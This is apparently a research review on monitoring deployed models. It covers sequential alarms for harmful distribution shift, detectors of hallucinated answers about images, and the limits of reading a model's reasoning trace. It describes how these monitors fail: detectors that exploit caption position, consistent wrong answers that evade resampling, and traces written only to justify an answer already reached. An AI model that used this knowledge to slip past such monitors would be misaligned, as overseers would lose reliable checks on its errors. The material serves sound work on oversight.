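The monitor raises an alarm when L > U + tolerance. If the running risk never exceeds the source risk by more than the tolerance, a false alarm can happen only if U is too low or L is too high at some point. If each has a 2.5% chance of happening, the probability of a false alarm anywhere in the stream is at most 5%. The proof assumes independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but it allows any kind of shift, including concept drift.

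The labels from before release affect the result more than one might expect. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of limited quantities, the margin that n labels leave at 95% confidence is

margin = √(ln 20 / 2n).

With 200 labels the margin is 8.7 percentage points, and with 2,000 it is 2.7. If a model gets 10% of its calibration cases wrong and the tolerance is 5 points, a monitor with 200 labels can't raise an alarm until it has shown that the running risk exceeds 23.7%. With 2,000 labels, that threshold falls to 17.7%. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 15,000 labels.

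Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable losses possible, so bounds that adapt to the actual variation are tighter. Podkopaev and Ramdas's adaptive bounds left a margin of about 2.5 points with 1,000 labels in a simulation, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.9 points at 95% confidence. An operator can also avoid the calibration margin by setting a fixed limit, such as a 15% error rate, instead of one relative to past performance.

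Because the method measures errors directly, it can avoid raising an alarm over a shift that looks serious but does little harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on altered ones, allowing a 10-point rise in error. Moving the digits around in the frame consistently triggered the alarm, although a person would barely notice the change, while blurring them or drawing zigzags over them did not.

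### What a running average hides

The running risk reacts slowly to a sudden drop after a long good period. Suppose a model gets 10% of 1,000 cases wrong and then 30% of every later batch. The running risk passes 15% only after another 333 cases. If the good period lasted 10,000 cases, it takes another 3,333. Even then, the monitor needs more time to gather enough evidence for an alarm.

Timans and colleagues test the risk at each moment instead of its average since release. But evidence of good performance can still accumulate and delay detection of a later drop. In the betting example, a fixed stake loses about 8% of the money per label while the error rate is 10%. After 1,000 such labels almost nothing is left, and if the error rate then rises to 30%, the monitor needs more than 1,200 further labels to reach $20. Betting only on a window of recent labels detects the drop sooner but raises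 the chance of a false alarm.

Change-point detection addresses this directly by testing whether the process changed at some unknown time. CUSUM, a classic method, tops the money up to a dollar before each bet if less than a dollar is left, so a long good period no longer delays an alarm. With these free top-ups, the money will probably reach any fixed threshold eventually, so the guarantee has to be weaker. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) proves that with a threshold of A dollars, the chance of a false alarm within the first m rounds is at most m/A. To keep this bound at 5% over 10,000 labeled cases, the threshold must be $200,000.

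Cao's analysis also gives an estimate of how many labels detection takes. If q is the highest acceptable error rate and r the new one, the number is about

ln A / [r·ln(r/q) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/(1 − q))].

The table applies this formula with q = 15%. The middle column uses a threshold of $20 and assumes that monitoring starts when the drop occurs. The last column uses $200,000 and allows the drop to come later.

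| New error rate | Labels if the test starts at the drop | Labels after a drop at an unknown time |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 2,000 | 8,100 |
| 20% | 330 | 1,350 |
| 25% | 89 | 360 |
| 30% | 42 | 170 |
| 40% | 16 | 67 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume stakes suited to the new error rate, which nobody knows in advance. Even so, after 10,000 good cases, detecting a jump in the error rate to 30% takes about 170 labels, compared with more than 3,333 for the running average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also applies change-point detection to harmful shifts and finds that the expected delay shrinks as the increase in loss grows.

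This field often reports the average time to a false alarm, which can mislead. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to turn any sequential test into a change-point detector by starting a new copy of the test at every step. If each copy has a 5% false-alarm probability, this method guarantees an average of only 20 steps before a false alarm. Cao constructs a monitor that can raise a false alarm immediately in 99 of 100 deployments and still have a long average, because the remaining deployment runs for so long without one. An operator should ask for the chance of a false alarm over a stated period.

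Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a running average because they want to detect lasting deterioration, and a brief dip in performance may not justify retraining a model. But for a model that reads X-rays, a week of bad results would matter even if the average error over the year stayed low.

An average over all cases can also hide a drop in performance for a small group. If a group makes up 2% of patients and its error rate rises from 10% to 60%, the overall rate rises by only 1 point. With a tolerance of 5 points, this rise does not count as harmful, so even unlimited labels would not justify an alarm. Dolin and colleagues raise this concern about clinical models and recommend controlling the combined error rate when many monitors run at once.

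Separate monitors for each group need few labels if the harm is large. With ten groups and a 0.5% error budget for each, the formula gives about 10 labels from the affected group to show that its error rate is 60% instead of the acceptable 15%, if monitoring starts at the change. A random sample would need about 500 labels to include 10 patients from a group that makes up 2% of the total, so sampling each group separately requires far fewer labels.

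Inputs to a chat assistant are not independent, because users adapt their prompts to earlier answers, and search results and tools influence what comes next (Xie, 2026, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*). Ten wrong answers in one conversation may all come from the same misunderstanding, so counting them as ten independent errors overstates the evidence. Xie recommends treating the whole interaction as the unit of analysis and looking for changes in a score such as the calibration error, the rate of user corrections or the error rate in one group.

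### Having a second model label the rest

Zhang and colleagues reduce the need for true labels by having a second model label the cases that lack them. Comparing the monitored model's answers with these synthetic labels gives a biased estimate of its error rate, because the second model also makes mistakes. They then estimate this bias from a small number of true labels.

Suppose the synthetic labels imply that the monitored model is wrong on 12% of the unlabeled cases. On the cases with true labels, the synthetic labels imply an error rate of 11%, but the true figure is 15%. The synthetic labels are therefore 4 points too favorable, and the corrected estimate is 12 + 4 = 16%. In general,

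estimate = T + η·(Sᵤ − Sₗ),

where T is the true error rate on the labeled cases, and Sᵤ and Sₗ are the error rates that the synthetic labels imply on the unlabeled and labeled cases. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. In the example η is 1, and with η = 0 the estimate uses only true labels.

Even if the second model is poor, the estimate is right on average as long as the labeled cases are a random sample of the same stream and η depends only on earlier data. The method, called *prediction-powered risk monitoring*, then computes a lower bound on the corrected running risk and applies the same alarm rule as before. Its guarantee against false alarms holds no matter how inaccurate the synthetic labels are.

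A good second model makes the estimate more precise. With the 15 unlabeled cases per labeled one that Zhang and colleagues use, their variance formula implies that the best η makes each true label as informative as about 1.9 true labels alone if the true and synthetic errors have a correlation of 0.7, and about 4.2 if the correlation is 0.9. Alarms don't come earlier by the same factor, because the corrected estimate for a single step can range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1, and the lower bound has to allow for this wider range. A weak second model can therefore slow detection. To limit this, the method recalculates η from the last 60 steps, which reduces the weight on synthetic labels when they are uninformative.

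Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, using questions from five collections on general knowledge, medicine, common sense and social situations. At each step they had one question with a true label and 15 without. From step 200 they added harder questions, which a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had not answered correctly. The true running risk passed the limit at step 280. Supervised monitoring with the single true label per step raised an alarm at about step 530, and prediction-powered monitoring raised one at about step 500.

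The saving of 30 true labels is modest, given that the second model had labeled about 8,000 questions by then. A stronger second model helps more. The table shows the average step at which the alarm came.

| Labeling model | η fixed at 1 | η adjusted over time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

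GPT-4.1 shortened the delay, counted from step 280, from about 250 steps to about 170. Zhang and colleagues selected the harder questions based on where a related model failed, which may have put the Qwen labeling models at a disadvantage.

In separate runs without a harmful shift, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the 15% target at every step. The default setting in the experiments allows a 25% probability of a false alarm in a stream, which is high for a hospital. A stricter setting would delay the alarms further.

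Qwen2-VL-2B can take images, but this experiment used only text questions, so the results provide no evidence about blurred images, a new scanner or captions attached to the wrong pictures. The guarantee would still apply in those cases, but the second model might fail on the same inputs as the first, and its labels would then save little.

Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-32, on photographs with gradually increasing noise. The true running risk passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the supervised one at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the test. When they tracked a squared loss, using the classifier's own confidence in place of a second model also helped a little, moving the alarm from step 790 to step 760.

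### Doing without labels after release

Some monitors use the same alarm rule with no labels after release, but they need an assumption about how the inputs relate to the correct answers, as the previous section explained. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be on each case. They use labeled data from before release to set a threshold that separates large errors from small ones, then track the share of new cases whose predicted error is above it.

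Suppose that before release, 3% of cases are above the threshold even though the model handled them well. If 20% of cases are above it after release, the monitor subtracts the 3% to estimate that at least 17% have large errors. This holds only if the share of mistaken flags has not increased. If a new scanner raises that share to 10%, only 10% of cases may have large errors, and the alarm could be false.

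Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on US census data. They trained a model to predict income in each state in 2014 and applied it to other states and to later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 1% of the harmful shifts. On artificial shifts in four other datasets, the main method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false.

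Another test of the monitor used photographs of faces, where the monitored model did badly on men with blond hair. The monitor detected the harm soon after such men began to appear more often. But they quickly came to make up almost the entire stream, so the test does not show that the monitor would detect harm to a group that remains small.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for models that keep adjusting themselves to new inputs after release. It uses the model's own uncertainty instead of a trained error predictor. Its assumption is weaker because it allows mistaken flags to increase as long as missed errors offset them. With heavy noise added to photographs, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It raised no alarm on satellite images from later years, where errors increased but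 remained within the tolerance. It even detected a model that had broken down and was giving every image the same label.

In the same study, the assumption behind Amoukou and colleagues' method failed when the loss recorded only whether a prediction was right or wrong. Schirmer and colleagues' assumption failed throughout one test, in which a model that did not adjust itself received very noisy images. An operator would not have known, because checking the assumption requires labels for data received after release. Using even a few true labels at each step, as Zhang and colleagues' method does, removes the need for the assumption.

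### Labels that come late or only for some cases

Most of these methods count how many labels are needed, but an operator also has to wait for them. Suppose a hospital takes 200 X-rays a day and a radiologist checks a random 1% of them. The 170 labels needed to detect a jump to 30% would take 85 days to arrive. Checking 10% would reduce this to about 9 days.

Cao shows that a small labeling budget also delays detection. If the monitor requests a label for one case in 100, a change just after a request goes unseen for the next 99 cases. Any schedule based only on past labels has a worst-case wait at least roughly this long, in addition to the time needed to gather evidence.

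Changes in the inputs can reduce the time needed to detect a drop in performance by showing when to collect more labels, but they don't justify an alarm by themselves. Cao trained an income model on census data from California and applied it elsewhere. The inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota had shifted by similar amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao's monitor therefore starts labeling every case when the inputs appear to have shifted, and raises an alarm only if those labels show too many errors.

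For harmful shifts on this task, the best schedule based on past labels took about 3.5 times as long as the input trigger with a budget of 1%, and more than 12 times as long with a budget of 0.2%. Tests of input shift can therefore be useful even when they can't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. But a harmless shift can use up the budget. In DC, where the model had improved, the trigger led to requests for more than 99% of the labels.

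The trigger also performs badly when errors increase but the inputs stay the same. In one such test, on a model that predicts travel times, it failed to detect the change within 200,000 cases in all 500 runs. A schedule based on past labels missed the change in 2 runs, and a combination of the two methods missed it in 49. The combination seems the safer choice when concept drift is possible, such as when clinical guidelines change.

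Some labels, such as whether a patient survives for a year, arrive late whatever the budget. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can process delayed batches, but the alarm then comes later by at least the length of the delay. If easy cases get their labels first, the model also looks better than it is until labels for the difficult cases arrive.

When true labels arrive only every k steps, Zhang and colleagues use Schirmer and colleagues' label-free bound for the steps in between. In an image test, this still raised alarms earlier than supervised monitoring, but it relies again on the assumption about mistaken flags.

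Labeling only selected cases causes a more serious problem. If a hospital takes biopsies only from patients the model flags, it learns about false positives but not about missed cancers, and more biopsies of flagged patients would not reveal them. Synthetic labels can't correct this bias either, because Zhang and colleagues' method requires the labeled cases to represent the whole stream.

The hospital can fix this by also testing a random sample of the other patients. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and tests show that 20 of those flags are wrong. The hospital also tests 90 of the other 900 at random and finds 3 missed cancers. Each patient in this sample represents ten, so the 3 missed cancers count as 30, and the estimated number of errors is 20 + 30 = 50, or 5% of all patients. Pooling the 190 tests without weighting them would give 12%. The weighted estimate is right on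 average, but it is less precise than an estimate from 190 random labels would be, because one more missed cancer in the sample would add 10 errors to the total.

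## Can single wrong answers about images be caught as they are given?

Monitors can flag many wrong answers about images as the model gives them. They work best on short questions like those their designers used, and they often miss errors that the model makes confidently and would repeat if asked again. Researchers call an error a hallucination when the model writes something the image does not support, such as mentioning a dog that isn't in the photograph.

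Most studies score these monitors by AUC (also written AUROC), here for telling wrong answers from right ones, with 50% for guessing. The monitors differ in what they need and what they cost:

| Monitor | What it needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's probability for each word | None, or one more run |
| Stated confidence | Only the model's text | Almost none |
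| Repeated answers | Only the model's text, plus a way to compare meanings | Five to ten more runs |
| Probe | The model's internal activations, and labeled answers for training | Almost none |
| Checking model | The image, question and answer | One run of a second model |

### How sure the model is

Garg and colleagues got a usable estimate of accuracy from confidence averaged over thousands of images, but picking out a single wrong answer is harder. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability distribution over its vocabulary for each one. The entropy of that distribution, −Σ p·log p, is zero if one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. A monitor can score an answer by its highest token entropy, so that one uncertain word is enough to raise the score.

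*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other methods that need no training, using twelve open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and five sets of questions about images. The table shows the average AUC for short, sentence-length and long answers, and the computation each method needs as a multiple of that for one ordinary answer.

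| Method | Cost | Short | Sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1× | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| Highest token entropy, from the answer itself | 1× | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| Highest token entropy, from an extra run | 2× | 75% | 64% | 57% |
| P(true) | 2× | 69% | 72% | 72% |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11× | 73% | 64% | 72% |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11× | 76% | 68% | 74% |

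The extra run helps because the models answered at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and a setting this low puts nearly all the probability on the most likely token, leaving little entropy to measure. A second run at a temperature of 1 restores the differences in entropy, and the user still gets the first answer.

To compute P(true), the monitor shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "true". This works better in larger models. In models with at least 26 billion parameters, it reached 76% on long answers, higher than every method that relies on repeated sampling.

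Operators of closed models often cannot see these probabilities and may have to ask the model for a confidence score instead. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe models that correct themselves repeatedly, arrive at a wrong answer and still report high confidence. The reported confidence depended little on the reasoning behind the answer, and training meant to improve the confidence scores could weaken that dependence further. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports an AUC of 49.5%, no better than guessing, for the confidence of a medical version of LLaVA. The paper's correction raised it to 55.1%.

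Confidence also reacts too weakly to poor inputs. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that a confidence threshold controlled errors on familiar videos, but that confidence fell too little when the visual evidence got worse, which is when an operator would most want it to fall.

A monitor with an AUC in the seventies still leaves many answers for people to check. In Seifi and colleagues' study, the models answered 61% of questions correctly on average. With a monitor that ranked answers perfectly, a model with that accuracy could answer 76% of questions and get no more than 20% of those wrong. The best single method allowed 46% under the same error limit.

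### When repeated answers disagree

Semantic entropy, first developed for text models, measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning rather than wording. The monitor samples several answers at a high temperature. A language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.

Suppose someone asks which bird is sitting on a fence, and ten answers split into six for a crow, three for a raven and one for a jackdaw. "A crow" and "It's a crow" count as the same answer. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

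−(0.6·ln 0.6 + 0.3·ln 0.3 + 0.1·ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or 2.30. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the crow. (Seifi and colleagues weight each group by the model's probabilities for its answers, but simple counts also work and need no access to the model.)

If glare makes the model take the crow for a pigeon every time, all ten answers are "a pigeon" and the entropy is zero, so the monitor gives this wrong answer its best score. Images make the problem worse because sampling changes the choice of words, but every run starts from the same encoding of the picture. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that overconfident encodings make the answers less varied, so semantic entropy understates the uncertainty.

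Consistent but wrong answers are not rare on difficult images. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 answered pairs of opposite questions about visual illusions. Its two answers were consistent in 92% of pairs, but both were right in only 61%. A monitor that checked only for contradictions would have missed the errors in the 31% of pairs where the answers were consistent but wrong.

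*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) is more optimistic about resampling. In its example, a model counts four baseball players in a picture of three and gives "Four" a probability of 92%. The paper argues that the model is likely to switch between "Four" and "Three" when sampled at different temperatures, which would expose the error. Higher temperatures may well cause such switching, but if each draw still had a 92% chance of being "Four", ten independent answers would all be "Four" about 43% of the time.

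Changing the input is another way to break up agreement on a wrong answer. Huy and colleagues alter only the image. For yes-or-no questions, *UHP Detection* (Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) also changes the wording. It turns "Is there a cat in the image?" into the statements "There is a cat in the image" and "There is no cat in the image". The model judges both statements on several altered copies of the image, then judges several rewordings of each on the original. A small classifier uses 14 measures of agreement to predict whether the first answer was wrong. On AMBER, a test of whether models make up objects, attributes and relations, this improved AUC by up to 18.7 points over the strongest earlier methods that need only the model's outputs.

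This method misses fewer of the errors that a model makes consistently, but it still misses some, because all 14 measures compare the model's answers with each other, not with the truth. If the model answers every statement about every altered copy as though the picture shows a cat, the measures are the same whether or not it does, and no classifier can use them to tell the two cases apart. The alterations also have to be mild enough to leave the content of the picture unchanged, so a consistent misreading may survive them all.

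Repeated sampling may not be the best use of computing time. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) measures how much the model's confidence varies across the words of its answer, and how much each word's probability changes when the image is removed. A confident answer that hardly depends on the image is suspicious. Across four medical models and three sets of questions, this method beat a sampling method called VASE by an average of 8 AUC points. It should help most when a model ignores the image, and less when the model misreads it.

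### Signals from inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, using answers labeled right or wrong. It takes almost no extra compute to run, but the operator needs access to the activations and usually new labels for each new model. Some probes predict errors before the model writes a single token, as *HALP* (2026) does for eight models.

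The best place to read the activations depends on the type of error. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as which country a pictured building is in. Activations at the image's position in the input best indicated whether the model had recognized the building. Those at the end of the question better predicted whether it would then get the country right.

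Probes can be very accurate on familiar data. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary probe on POPE, a collection of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. For LLaVA-1.5, the probe's AUC was 94.7%, compared with 77.4% for average token entropy. On AMBER, the figures were 77.5% and 62.1%.

However, the same trained detector can give very different results in different studies. In the *VIB-Probe* study, an attention-based detector called DHCP reached 94.9% on POPE with LLaVA-1.5. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports only 60.7% for DHCP on the same benchmark with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The two studies' figures for token entropy are only about 4 points apart (77.4% and 81.1%), so the difficulty of the questions does not explain the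 gap. A more likely cause is a difference in how the two teams trained the detector or divided the data, and an operator who trains one could get either result.

Other detectors use internal signals without any training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found that some of them depend on a shortcut, which is the object's position in the caption. Models tend to describe prominent objects first and make things up later. Chen and colleagues therefore scored each object only by how far into the caption it appeared, without using the image or the meaning of the text. This score had an average AUC of 79.7% across six models, compared with 81.3% for the best of seven real detectors.

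They then deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it closer to the start, and compared the effect with that of replacing those sentences with uninformative text. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for 93% and 98% of the change in the scores of two attention-based detectors. Both detectors also performed almost as well when a blank gray image replaced the photograph.

The shortcut fails when the model describes things in a different order. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, the two attention-based detectors fell to nearly chance level. The photographs were the same, so a monitor that checked only the images would not have detected the change. Detectors that compare each word with regions of the image did better. Combining all seven detectors with word position gave an AUC of 89%, about 6 points higher than position alone.

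### A second model that checks the answer

A checking model receives the image, the question and the answer, and judges whether they fit together. In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 9,000 answers from six small models, where the monitor had to find the individual wrong words. They report F1, which balances missed words against false alarms. On the five models they treat as familiar, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 70.5% without special training, compared with 57.8% for the best probes, which they trained separately for each model, and 24.7% for token entropy. GPT-6.1-sol had helped to produce the labels, which may have inflated its score, but a smaller checker that Shi and colleagues trained did almost as well (70.1%).

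Checking an answer is easier if the answering model shows its evidence. In *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026), the answering model zooms in on the parts of the image it uses. A small second model, based on Google's Gemma-3-4B, then scores whether the answer is right, whether the zoomed-in crop contains the relevant part of the image, and whether the answer fits the crop. The monitor accepts the answer if a weighted sum of the three scores is high enough.

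This adds less than a cent per 100 questions to an average answering cost of $1.85, while asking each question five times costs $9.83. Agreement among five answers worked better on one benchmark of high-resolution photographs, where it let the models answer 59% of questions at a 5% error limit, compared with 43% for SIEVES. On a more varied benchmark with diagrams, tables and aerial images, agreement let them answer 0% and SIEVES 3%.

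### Testing a detector on data it was not tuned for

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer between datasets. Their detector measures how the model's attention moves across the image from one layer to the next. It then grays out the 30% of the image that received the most attention and records how far the probability of the answer falls. A small network turns these numbers into a score. They trained the detector on POPE or on VOC, another set of questions about objects in photographs, and tested it on other data. The table gives the AUC of this detector, of the same detector trained on data like the test data, and of token entropy, which needs no training.

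| Model | Training data → test data | Trained on similar data | Trained on other data | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE → VOC | 94.9% | 86.7% | 85.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VOC → POPE | 81.4% | 74.8% | 81.1% |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | POPE → VOC | 92.8% | 82.6% | 89.9% |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | VOC → POPE | 81.1% | 75.5% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE → VOC | 92.1% | 87.6% | 90.9% |
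| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VOC → POPE | 82.5% | 74.4% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE → AMBER, objects | 87.1% | 73.2% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE → AMBER, attributes | 80.8% | 76.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE → AMBER, relations | 73.1% | 66.4% | 55.4% |

Wen and colleagues' detector scored 4 to 14 points lower when it was trained on different data from the test data. They emphasize that it still beat DHCP in all nine of these transfers, but token entropy beat it in seven. An operator who expects unfamiliar questions might do better with entropy, the simpler signal, as long as the answers are short. On captions, the trained detector did much better than entropy when tested on familiar data (87.4% against 72.6% for LLaVA).

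In text models, probes trained on one dataset can fail completely on another. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on HaluEval. Their AUC was between 18% and 47%, so they tended to rate wrong answers as more trustworthy than right ones. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 99%, so the activations did contain information about which answers were right, but in a different direction from the one the first probes had learned. The paper recommends training on several datasets at once.

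HalluWord tests a different kind of shift, in which the answering model changes. Shi and colleagues trained a probe on LLaVA's labeled answers, then learned to map other models' activations to LLaVA's without further labels. On answers from Qwen3.5-4B, the transferred probe had an AUC of 91% but an F1 of only 47.8%, compared with 67.7% on LLaVA. Only about 7% of Qwen3.5-4B's words were wrong, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms relative to correct ones. An F1 near 48% could mean that the probe finds about half of the wrong words and that about half of its alarms are false.

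The trained checking model transferred better. Its F1 fell from 70.1% on the five familiar models to 64.5% on Qwen3.5-4B, but GPT-6.1-sol, which had no special training on any of these models, fell by almost as much (70.5% to 65.8%). Most of the drop therefore seems to come from Qwen3.5-4B's answers being harder to check. Training raised the checker's F1 by 12.5 points on the familiar models and 12.2 on the new one. The questions came from the same five sources throughout, so these results give little evidence of how well the checker would work on new kinds of images.

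Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained their checker on one open model's answers to questions about photographs and financial documents. They then tested it on five other benchmarks, which include pictures taken by blind people and questions written to fool models, and on answers from two other models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro.

The SIEVES results use coverage, the share of questions a model can answer within an error limit, instead of AUC. With a checker trained only to judge correctness, average coverage over limits from 1% to 30% was 26.7% on familiar questions and 24.1% on unfamiliar ones. With SIEVES, which also scores the visual evidence, it was 26.6% and 27.0%. Scoring the evidence made almost no difference on familiar questions and helped only on unfamiliar ones, so a comparison on familiar questions alone would not have shown the benefit.

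Coverage was still low when errors had to be rare. Gemini-3-Pro was right on 81% of the questions written to fool models. With perfect ranking, it could have answered 90% of them with a 10% error rate, but with SIEVES it could answer only 33% at that rate.

A checker's ranking of answers by reliability can also hold up on new inputs even if the threshold for giving an answer needs to change. In one test, Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose a threshold on familiar questions and kept it for o3's answers on the new benchmarks, counting 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions, compared with 6.6 for the checker that judged only correctness. But the old threshold made the system decline far too often on HR-Bench, a set of high-resolution photographs, where it scored 17.9. Because o3 was right on 82% of those questions,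 answering all of them would have scored 82 − 2 × 18 = 46.

Of the signals in these studies, token entropy on short answers and separate checking models that examine the image have worked best when inputs shift. Attention-based signals have worked worst, at least for captions. Much of this evidence comes from small open models, some from 2023, and larger models may behave differently.

### Does the checker make the same mistakes?

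Many vision-language models have similar image encoders, which may limit how well one model can check another's answers. If the encoder loses a detail, a checker with the same encoder can't recover it and may approve the wrong answer with high confidence.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether a model's activations contained the evidence it needed, such as an object's color or material, when it gave a wrong answer. They estimate that the evidence was there in 84% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. A checker that shares the model's encoder could in principle catch these errors, but it would have little chance of catching those where the evidence was missing.

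HalluWord's results allow a rough test of the objection about shared errors, because some checkers belong to the same family as the models they check. If shared errors were a serious problem, a Qwen checker should do unusually badly on answers from Qwen models. The untrained Qwen3.8-27B scored on average 12.5 points below GPT-6.1-sol on the two Qwen models and 13.3 points below it on the other four. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 16.8 points below GPT-6.1-sol on a model from its own family and 17.6 below it on the rest. Neither gap was larger within the checker's own family. This is weak evidence, since models in one family need not have the same encoder, and an overall score could hide a few shared mistakes. A better test would change only the checker's encoder and count how many of the checked model's errors the checker approved.

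Models can make the same errors even when their image encoders differ. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents six cases in which three independently trained models with different encoders gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. In each case, the models' answers hardly depended on the relevant part of the image. These cases were selected because all three models failed, so they do not show how common such errors are.

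Checkers also have weaknesses. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) points out that vision-language models, which developers increasingly use as checkers, often miss small but important mismatches between an image and its description. *VLTest* (2026) searches for combinations of image and text that make models fail. As a precaution, it uses a judge that shares neither a model family nor an image encoder with the models it tests, but human annotators found that the judge sometimes did not detect that a change to the input had changed the correct answer.

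## Does a model's written reasoning reveal what it took from the image?

A model's written reasoning often shows that misleading text swayed its answer, but it is a much poorer guide to what the model took from the image. Many recent models reason step by step in writing before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, gives a monitor more information than the answer alone. The monitor is usually a second language model that reads the problem and the trace, then answers a question about them, such as whether a suggestion in the prompt influenced the answer.

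The reasoning trace is text, but the model processes the image as activations. If a model writes "the angle is 50°", it may have read that from the image, guessed it from similar problems or written it to justify an answer it had already reached. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) points out that activations can lead straight to an answer, with the trace serving only as a justification. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that a monitor that reads text can detect an influence only if the text contains some evidence of it. Some models also add zoomed-in crops of the image to their traces, as *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) describes. These crops show where the model zoomed in, but not how it interpreted the details.

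### Early answers usually stay

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied how answers develop during reasoning in 18 open models from the Qwen and InternVL families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Twelve were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The other six had extra training in multi-step reasoning. All 18 answered multiple-choice questions about mathematical diagrams, physics problems and school science.

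After each reasoning step, the researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to each answer option. Later steps mostly strengthened the early favorite, whether it was right or wrong. In a test with no limit on the number of steps, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B settled on its correct answers after 1.3 steps on average, and in at least half of those cases it had settled before writing anything. The reasoning-trained version took a median of six steps to settle on its correct answers but only one to settle on its wrong ones.

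In one example, two lines cross and the question asks for the angle opposite one of 50°. Two Qwen models treated the angles as neighbors and calculated 180° − 50° = 130°, although opposite angles are equal. The rule is valid for neighboring angles, but the models had misread the figure and did not check it again in any later step. A monitor without the image would find nothing wrong with either trace.

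The mathematics problems come from MathVerse, a benchmark with five versions of each problem that move information step by step from the text into the image. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues measured the net gain from reasoning, which is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects minus the share of initially right ones that it makes wrong. The table gives the net gain in percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B, calculated from their counts for 436 problems per version.

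| Version | What the text contains | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | The full problem | 48 | 56 |
| Text-lite | A shorter description | 43 | 48 |
| Vision-intensive | Little beyond the key conditions | 33 | 46 |
| Vision-dominant | The question and implicit cues | 30 | 39 |
| Vision-only | Nothing, because the question is in the image | 21 | 35 |

Reasoning helped both models less as more of the problem moved into the image. On the vision-only version, the instruction-tuned model changed 47 of its 153 initially correct answers to wrong ones. By contrast, the reasoning-trained InternVL3.5 models gained slightly more on problems that depended heavily on the image.

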